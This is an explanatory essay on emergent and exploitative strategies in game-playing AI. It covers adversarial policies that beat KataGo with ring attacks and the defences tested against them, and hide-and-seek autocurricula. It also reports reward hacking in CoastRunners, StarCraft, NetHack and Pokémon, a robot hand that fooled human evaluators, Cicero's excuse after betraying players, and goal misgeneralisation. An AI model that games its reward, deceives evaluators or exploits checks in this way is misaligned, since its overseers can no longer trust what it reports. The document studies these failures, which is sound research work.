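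A longer record of professional games makes AlphaGo's influence on human play less clear. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another. The researchers placed stones at random, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area shifted, and combined the linked shifts into one "tension" score for the whole board. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was highest in 2016–2019, which means that players were leaving more fights unresolved at once. But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were already improving through tree search. The researchers also cite work in which players converged on fewer patterns after AlphaGo, so individual games may be novel even if play is less varied overall.

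### Oversized bets and abandoned homelands

In poker, players can't see each other's cards. Libratus, developed by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown explains that people usually bet between $25 and $100 when there is $100 in the pot, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Even a player with the second-best possible hand then had to decide whether the program had the best one or was bluffing, and some took five minutes to decide. Professionals had avoided bets this large because they associated them with bad players. Brown says such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

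Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as based on a neural network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead attribute Brown and Sandholm's victory to counterfactual regret minimisation, which does not need a neural network. This method also uses self-play. For each decision, it calculates how much more each alternative would have earned, and adds up these "regrets" over many hands. In the basic version of the method, a program with totals of 3 for betting, 1 for calling and −2 for folding will next bet 75% of the time and call 25%. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the program's strategies over time approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Overbets can therefore emerge without anyone recommending them, though they come from a different kind of learning than AlphaGo's.

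In Diplomacy, up to seven players command the European powers before the First World War and depend on alliances. Meta introduced two agents for the game in 2022. Diplodocus plays the version without communication, and Cicero plays the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues about the unusual strategies he had seen. Playing Germany, normally an army-based power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. This left its western border open to France, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

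Zijlstra now pushes for defensible areas such as Scandinavia much earlier. He suspects that the full German opening would improve his average, but he still won't play it because he hates the idea of throwing away a good game. Dharna and colleagues see a general pattern in which agents trained to maximise average reward accept risks that people avoid for the sake of consistent results. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in Diplomacy is one player's recollections, with no count of how often the gambles succeeded.

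Some of the behaviour that surprised people in Cicero's play was not emergent. Cicero often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray, because its developers had made its messages match its plans and had filtered out strategically harmful messages. Later it might apologise for not having seen a message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human games.

The same training can produce both inventive and exploitable play. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden armies, first on human games and then by self-play. It ranked among the top 25 players and manoeuvred in ways that Straka and Schmid had not seen even from the best players. But when the second stage was self-play alone, the agent became so aggressive that experienced players could fend it off. Straka and Schmid had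 to reward material advantage and train the agent against a wider range of its past opponents.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in KataGo, which learned much as AlphaGo Zero did and plays far better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could submit any position to KataGo's network but could not inspect the weights, and during games it could make only legal moves.

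The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. These wins relied partly on a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go, under which a few scattered enemy stones can cancel a large territory. To prevent this, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and trained a new adversary.

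That adversary found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is well beyond the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

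Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it had found a weakness in KataGo that other programs partly shared. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although all its predictions were based on KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

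### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it could win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of new ring attacks on each defence. The May 2023 figure is from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

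| Defended program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

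The defences did make attacks harder. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the defender's training computation, beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations and worked less well against deeper search.

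In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a slightly later design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Their network played the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 23.9% of 720 games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. However, both networks had learned from human games. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary against their network, and the earlier defences had held up against old attacks too. KataGo's training has continued, so none of these figures shows how vulnerable a current version is.

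### A missing concept, or a blind spot like any other?

The failures could mean that Go programs don't understand something any amateur does, that a group in a ring can be captured like any other. Alternatively, every player may have blind spots, and researchers found KataGo's because they could study a frozen copy over a huge number of games. Nobody can do this to a human professional, who would remember the last defeat and change tactics. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years without noticing the weakness, so it can't have mattered much in normal play.

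How people and programs respond once the weakness is known helps to separate these explanations. A person who has been shown the attack can guard against all its forms. Tseng and colleagues point out that the differences between the ring attacks are subtle to humans and hardly affect how difficult the attacks are for them to stop. But a slightly different shape inside the ring was enough to make the attack work against the programs again, even after extensive training on other rings. This is good evidence that the programs had not learned the general rule. The attack with the two stones fits the idea of scattered blind spots better, since it exploits a different mistake. The missing concept is also narrow, since the same programs judge most other groups better than any professional.

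The type of network cannot be the whole cause, because the transformer program also misjudged rings, even on an 11 by 11 board. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. If both copies of a program rate a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so neither loses a game because of the error. Self-play can produce an autocurriculum, a series of increasingly hard problems that competing agents create for each other, but that series leaves out problems that neither agent has learned to create. Training against a varied population of opponents may avoid this, though Tseng and colleagues did not test it on Go.

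### One method, three agents

Soon after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use board symmetries, which chess and shogi lack. Its network design and settings were the same for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of random exploration. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its network must have been much better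 at choosing which moves to examine.

Plaat calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot represent a move in Go. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the method as most directly applicable to games where both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. Poker does not meet the first condition, and Diplomacy meets neither.

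### Go, poker and Diplomacy under the four tests

The Go programs handle small changes with mixed success. In almost every game against ordinary opponents, they cope with positions that have never occurred before. But adversaries defeated these same programs, which no professional could beat, just by playing in an unfamiliar style. The rules and the board stayed the same.

As with Atari, the learning method extends to new games, but none of the trained agents described here was shown to play a second game.

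The clearest transfer outside games was to people, who took up the programs' ideas. Cicero could negotiate in English, but only about Diplomacy. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) called the program a "critical step" toward using AI on major problems and suggested that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and new materials. Their hopes, like the earlier ones for DQN, were for the method rather than the trained network.

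AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a three-day run and 29 million in a 40-day run. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. As in the Atari comparison, human players had a head start, since they could draw on Go knowledge that Silver and colleagues say people accumulated from millions of games over thousands of years.

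## Hide-and-seek: tool use and teamwork that arose from competition

OpenAI trained competing agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six stages of strategy, in which hiders built forts, seekers used ramps to climb in, and each side kept finding ways to counter the other. Nobody had programmed or directly rewarded any use of the objects. OpenAI suggested that this kind of training "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior", but the results of its own follow-up tests were more modest.

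### The arena and the reward

A game lasts 240 time steps and has one to three players on each side. Every game takes place in a newly generated arena with fixed walls, movable boxes and ramps. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab an object to move it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The simulator gives the agents the positions of the objects and players in view, so they don't have to recognise boxes from pixels.

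For the first 96 steps, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. At every later step, each hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Each hider therefore scores 144 if the team hides perfectly and zero if it is visible half the time. Since one exposed hider lowers the whole team's reward, hiders benefit from helping their teammates hide.

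The only other reward term is a penalty for straying too far from the play area. This penalty prevents a strategy that Dharna and colleagues recount, in which hiders ran away forever behind a wall.

The agents learned by self-play, each acting on its own observations and memory.

### Six stages

At first, the agents moved at random. The seekers then learned to chase and the hiders to run away.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to use the preparation phase to build forts. They dragged boxes together or against walls and locked them, so the seekers could not see in or take the forts apart. The seekers' skill at chasing was now of little use.

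The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in. They could carry ramps from the start, but gained nothing by it until the hiders were regularly sitting behind walls.

After only 10 million more games, the hiders learned to respond by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their fort. This used up preparation time, so it helped if different hiders moved different objects.

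The researchers expected no further strategies. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp and stepping onto the box. They then "surfed" the box to the fort. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, and a box it is holding beneath it moves with it. Box surfing is a borderline case of reward hacking, since it exploits an oddity of the simulator but still does what the seekers were meant to do.

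In the last stage, the hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter, so the seekers had nothing to surf on. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this happened after 458 million games.

This is a clear example of an autocurriculum. The reward rule stayed the same, but each new strategy changed which actions earned reward for the other team. The hiders' forts gave the seekers the practice they needed to get past them, whereas self-play in Go did not expose the programs' weakness with rings of stones.

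### What the progression depended on

In the runs that Baker and colleagues timed, the agents reached the fourth stage after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion frames. This took 34 hours, with many games running at once. In describing the stages, they give a somewhat lower figure of about 110 million games.

The result also depended on the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. Larger batches greatly shortened training time, though they hardly changed the number of games needed once the batch size was 32,000 or more. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the games allotted to them. An experimenter with less computing power might have concluded that hide-and-seek leads to little more than fort-building.

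When the researchers randomised the arena less, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for cruder strategies, such as running away with a box as a shield. Changing the rules so that each agent had its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, greatly increased the experience required. But tool use also appeared in versions of the game that involved food, so it wasn't limited to one set of rules.

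The agents found the strategies themselves, but people had designed a world in which those strategies were possible and useful. For example, the agents had one action for grabbing and another for locking, and the ramps were the right height for the boxes.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Agents can also learn to handle objects without opponents if they are rewarded for novelty, as Agent57 was in Atari. Baker and colleagues tried this in the same arena by counting how often an agent had visited each situation and rewarding it for reaching rare ones.

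The outcome depended on what the program counted. If it counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes around a lot but without any apparent purpose. If it counted everything the agents could observe, they could find novelty almost anywhere and interacted with the boxes much less. The designers didn't have to choose what to count for the hide-and-seek agents, and human observers could make sense of what those agents did with the boxes.

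OpenAI concluded that competition would scale better than curiosity to complex environments. The experiment supports this for one arena and a few kinds of curiosity. It is weaker evidence of which agents had learned more, because people find a shelter easier to interpret than scattered boxes, and a game about hiding favours shelters.

### Five transfer tests

The agents' reward could not settle the question either, because when one side's gain is the other's loss, both can improve while their average rewards stay the same. Baker and colleagues therefore devised five tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek. They trained the hide-and-seek network further on each task and compared it with two others, one first trained with a curiosity reward and one trained from scratch.

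| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move away and report how many went left or right | Slightly worse than the curiosity network |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock boxes in different rooms in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
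| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the network from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

The last result is the most informative because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games, yet they learned to build one around a cylinder no faster than a network with no experience. OpenAI acknowledges that hide-and-seek training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". It adds that the agents could clearly move objects precisely but could not use that skill elsewhere after a little further training.

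Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused. They think hide-and-seek training helped in some cases because the network reused its representations of objects and rooms. A network can reuse these without being able to reuse a whole skill like building.

This matters for claims of generality because the tests were easy. The physics, objects and controls were familiar, and the agents were allowed to practise. A person who could build a fort to hide in would need no practice to build one around a cylinder. The three small gains are real evidence of transfer, which the Atari and Go agents did not provide, but they show far less transfer than someone watching videos of the game might expect. OpenAI expected more varied environments to produce more reusable skills.

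### Capture the Flag

DeepMind had already trained agents to work in teams in a game they saw only as pixels. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag home, and tagging an opponent sent that player back to base. Every game had a new map.

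Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because the result comes after thousands of actions. So the researchers trained 30 agents together and gave each its own set of rewards for 13 events in the game, such as capturing a flag. They periodically copied the networks and reward settings of stronger agents to weaker ones, with small random changes. Winning therefore determined what the agents were rewarded for.

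The agents' teamwork changed over 450,000 games. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate, but later they mostly stopped doing this and defended their own base more often. They also learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, as human players do. The rise in defence is only partly emergent, because the penalty for losing a flag had grown in the meantime. The list of rewarded events did not include following a teammate or waiting for the flag.

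In a tournament with 40 experienced players of first-person games, on maps that were new to everyone, teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A person beat a pair of agents only when teamed with an agent, and then only 5% of the time. According to DeepMind's project summary, *Capture the Flag*, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human players.

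The comparison was not entirely fair. The agents hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in about half the time. These advantages don't account for the whole difference, because strong human players still won only 21% of the time against agents that DeepMind trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. The human teammates in the tournament were not allowed to talk to each other, which probably hurt them more.

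Two professional game testers who could talk to each other found a weakness. They played the same pair of agents on one fixed map for six hours, drew the routes the agents preferred, and planned captures that avoided those routes. After that they won consistently, but they won only 25% of games when the map changed every game. Unlike KataGo's weakness with rings, this one was tied to a particular map.

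### Tit-for-tat between selfish learners

Teammates in both games shared an interest in winning. Cooperation is harder to obtain when each agent has its own reward, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is worth one point more whatever the other player does, so each player does best to defect if they meet only once.

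Repeating the game changes this. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With γ at 0.96, always defecting against tit-for-tat gives a reward of 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a return of −48, while always cooperating gives a return of −25.

Ordinary RL agents usually fail to discover this. Each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts to its current behaviour, and both end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, had the agents take each other's learning into account. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two policies, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead increases

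V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent is about to make in its next learning step. That change depends on how the first agent plays. If the first agent answers defection with defection, the other's next step will be toward cooperation, which benefits the first agent.

At the end of 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues estimated the probability of tit-for-tat at 81% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners. The LOLA agents, which had access to each other's exact settings, averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for the ordinary learners. In a larger game about collecting coins, LOLA agents cooperated by leaving most of the other player's coins alone. About 80% of the coins they took were their own, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other player's settings from its moves.

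LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, even when that agent is using LOLA too. *COLA* (2022), a paper on correcting this inconsistency, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant". *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme example in the game of chicken, where two players drive at each other and both lose 100 points if they crash. Each LOLA agent drove straight ahead to force the other to swerve, and their average score was about −86.

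Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats a series of rounds as one move in a longer game. The other agent learns after each series, and M-FOS chooses its own next policy to maximize its total reward over 100 such updates. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. The opponent would have scored higher by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, and then exploited it. Against a copy of itself, M-FOS averaged −1.01, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, after training in which copies gradually replaced ordinary learners. It also exploited LOLA when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm, but the version trained by RL only matched LOLA's score.

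The agents had never been shown tit-for-tat, so it was emergent. But the designers of LOLA and M-FOS had built in the idea of influencing another learner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation from ordinary RL without building in that idea. Their agents played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to infer the type of opponent from its moves. Variety was as important here as in the hide-and-seek arena. Agents that trained only against one another fell back into mutual defection, and so did agents that were told who their opponent was.

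### Is it tool use in the sense used for animals?

Biologists often define tool use by behaviour, as handling an object to achieve something the animal couldn't with its body alone. By that standard, a seeker that carries a ramp to a fort is using a tool, though locking boxes together is closer to building a nest.

Tool use in animals also attracts attention as a sign of intelligence because some animals can use objects to solve problems they have not met before. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether experiments such as hide-and-seek are meant to imitate the way evolution fits a species to a particular niche or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve new problems on the spot.

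The evidence from hide-and-seek points mostly to the first. Ramp use took tens of millions of games to develop, and Baker compared each new skill to a beneficial mutation. The agents did adjust to a new layout in every game, which requires more than repeating a fixed routine. But their experience gave them no advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder, a simple test of using familiar objects for a new purpose. Baker told the magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". It is fair to call the agents' use of a ramp tool use, but it doesn't justify the conclusions that people draw when a crow or a chimpanzee solves an unfamiliar problem.

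### How far the abilities reached

These agents handled small changes to the game better than most Atari agents did, at least where training had included similar changes. The Capture the Flag agents are the best example. They played well on unseen maps, with unfamiliar human teammates and in teams of different sizes. But the testers' success on the fixed map shows that the agents still had habits a patient opponent could exploit.

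The five transfer tests are the most direct evidence of whether skills carry over to new games, and they showed small gains at best. DeepMind reported early success with the full version of Quake III, including other game modes, but achieved this by extending the training method.

None of these experiments tested the agents outside games. OpenAI ran all its hide-and-seek tests in the simulator, although Quanta Magazine introduced the strategies as ones that "could transfer to the real world".

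At one minute each, the 458 million games of hide-and-seek would take about 870 years to play without a break. The Capture the Flag agents' 450,000 five-minute games would take a little over four years. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, describes agents that seem to need far less experience. These agents, built on pretrained models, played one-on-one hide-and-seek from images and wrote down what they had learned after each round for the next agent to use. They were building shelters by round 4 and using ramps by round 10.

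The report cautions against reading these figures as a direct efficiency ratio, and describes the agents as applying knowledge of tools they already had. That knowledge probably came from text about forts and ramps, and perhaps about OpenAI's experiment too, so it counts as prior knowledge on Chollet's measure. The new agents quickly applied such knowledge in a physical game, which the older agents could not do even with their own building skills.

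## CoastRunners, StarCraft, NetHack and Pokémon: agents that score without playing as intended

Box surfing in hide-and-seek was a borderline case of reward hacking. In clearer cases, agents have collected high rewards without playing the game as intended. Dharna and colleagues recount examples from the boat race CoastRunners, the war game StarCraft, the dungeon game NetHack, and Pokémon. Some come from a badly chosen reward and others from a gap in the rules of the simulated world, though a designer can often fix the same fault by changing either the reward or the rules.

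### A boat race without a finish

The racing game CoastRunners gives players points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Most people, though, take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe using the score as an agent's reward because they had assumed it would reflect how well a player raced.

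The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

An invented race shows why circling can be the better choice. Let γ be 0.99. Suppose the finish is 100 steps away and pays 20 points, while a loop pays 3 points every 10 steps forever. The two returns are

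finish: 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3

loop: 3 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = 3 × 0.99¹⁰ ÷ (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 28.4

The first three rewards from the loop are together worth slightly more than the finish. The finish would have to give about 78 points to be the better choice. Changing the discount factor γ would not make finishing better than looping either. A higher γ gives more weight to the finish but also to all the later laps of the loop, and a lower γ gives the finish almost no weight. At any value of γ, the finish would need to give at least 77 points.

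An agent that circles in this race is therefore doing what its reward favours, and a better learning method would only make it circle more reliably. The mistake was assuming that an agent would have to race well to score well.

Points for targets resemble what researchers call a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to the real goal. DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to illustrate that such bonuses can change which policy is best, unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designers give every situation a value Φ, with zero for the end of the game, and at each step they pay the agent

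γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

In potential-based reward shaping, an agent that earns a bonus for reaching a state loses it again, after discounting, when it leaves. The bonuses therefore add up to the same total for every route from a given start, so a boat can't gain by going in circles. CoastRunners has no such deduction, so the boat keeps its points when it turns back for more.

### Shields that grow back

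The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side, and the agents have to coordinate their attacks. To give them frequent feedback, the designers rewarded damage to an enemy unit's health or energy shield.

One of the game's factions, the Protoss, has shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let Protoss shields recover and then damage them again, instead of destroying the units. Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 80 of shield. Destroying it earns credit for 180 points of damage, while stripping its shield three times earns credit for 240 and leaves the unit available to be damaged again.

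Removing the bonus for damage does not guarantee proper play. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the challenge, recalls experiments without reward shaping in which the agents' rewards rose as hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them. The reward was reasonable, but the simulator had a loophole, which the researchers closed by changing what happened at the boundary.

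Both accounts come from the researchers' recollections and give no figures for how often the agents did these things, so they are good evidence that such exploits happen, but not of how common they are.

### Camping and hallucinating in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game. To win, a player must fight and solve puzzles in a dungeon that changes every game, retrieve an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so a reward only for winning would give them almost nothing to learn from. Instead, researchers commonly use the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends.

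In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Going deeper would have brought them closer to the amulet but was more dangerous. Dharna and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high score may be a fair sign of progress among ordinary players, but it stops being one when agents are trained on it, because training favours any way of raising the score.

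A later experiment gave agents the more specific goal of reaching the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The researchers used a method called Motif, which turns a language model's judgments of what looks like progress into an extra reward. Their agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, where earlier methods had often failed.

But the agent had stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating it makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

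Previous methods had not found this trick. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more thoroughly and so encounter rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a loophole can go unnoticed for years because agents are too weak to reach it, and an environment that looks safe with one agent may be unsafe with a better one.

### Flowers and water in Pokémon

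In Pokémon Red, players travel between towns, train a team of creatures and win badges by defeating gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins its first badge. Peter Whidden therefore began by rewarding his agent for novelty. His program stored shrunken copies of earlier screens and compared each new screen with them. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen too.

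At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the movements of flowers, water and people kept combining into new pictures. These earned rewards more easily than travelling to the next town. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after the idea of a novelty-seeking agent getting stuck in front of a screen full of static.

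Whidden solved this by raising how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones to count as new. Suppose the flowers and water change 3% of the picture. With a threshold of 2%, the agent earns a reward every time they form a new pattern. With a threshold of 5%, it earns nothing from them and has to go elsewhere for rewards. After the change, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

Dharna and colleagues note that the trap depended on the agent seeing individual pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would not have kept finding them new, though it might have found other novelty in the descriptions it received.

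### Replacing the score with human judgment

After the CoastRunners experiment, OpenAI suggested several ways to avoid writing a reward by hand. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could judge its behaviour as it learned. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer what players normally try to do, as a person who has played other racing games expects to aim for the finish line.

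In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents using human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in which the agent came closer to its goal. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object. The evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, so they rewarded it for this. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

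Human feedback can therefore replace one imperfect measure with another. It may well have stopped the boat, since an evaluator can easily see that a boat going in circles is not winning a race. It works less well when the evaluator cannot see whether the agent has done the task. OpenAI also warned that inferring the goal from other games could go wrong, because a rule that holds in many racing games may not hold in a new one.

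### CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The learned goal earns high reward in training, but the agent continues to pursue it competently in new situations where it no longer matches the intended goal.

The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with many layouts, but always with the coin at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

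During training, the agents earned the same reward whether they learned to collect the coin or to go to the far right. Varying the layouts did not help because the coin was still always at the far right. Placing the coin at a random position in a small share of the training levels made the agents miss it less often.

The boat gets more reward by circling the lagoon than by racing, so a better reward would fix its behaviour. The CoinRun agent gets less reward by running past the coin than by collecting it, so it needs more varied training instead. The opponent's paddle in Pong was a similar coincidence, but many Pong agents played badly once it was gone, whereas the CoinRun agents still moved skilfully to the wrong place.

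In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goal an agent learns when several would fit its training. They placed agents in small mazes with one object to reach, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. It could succeed by learning to go to crosses, to red things or to any object at all. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal, then trained 96 copies of them on a second goal. They tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

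One might expect erratic behaviour, since the agents had never had to choose between objects. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent and predicting its choices with the formula

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88% of the time. The researchers estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them.

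Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Agents also kept pursuing goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when those goals no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that already heads for crosses can reach a black cross without learning anything about black. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

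Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts such preferences from the training history alone. It represents an agent by a few numbers, such as how much the agent values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. The model fitted a larger set of 298 agents well and worked for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. The results suggest that goal misgeneralisation follows regular patterns and that looking only at the last stage of training can miss its cause. They come from toy mazes with simple objects, so they do not show that anyone could forecast the goals of a large system.

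### Inventive search or no grasp of the purpose?

People draw opposite conclusions from these cases. Dharna and colleagues attribute them to the same creative process that produced AlphaGo's Move 37, applied to badly specified objectives. Others point to the CoastRunners agent, which drives its burning boat in circles, and conclude that it doesn't understand what a race is.

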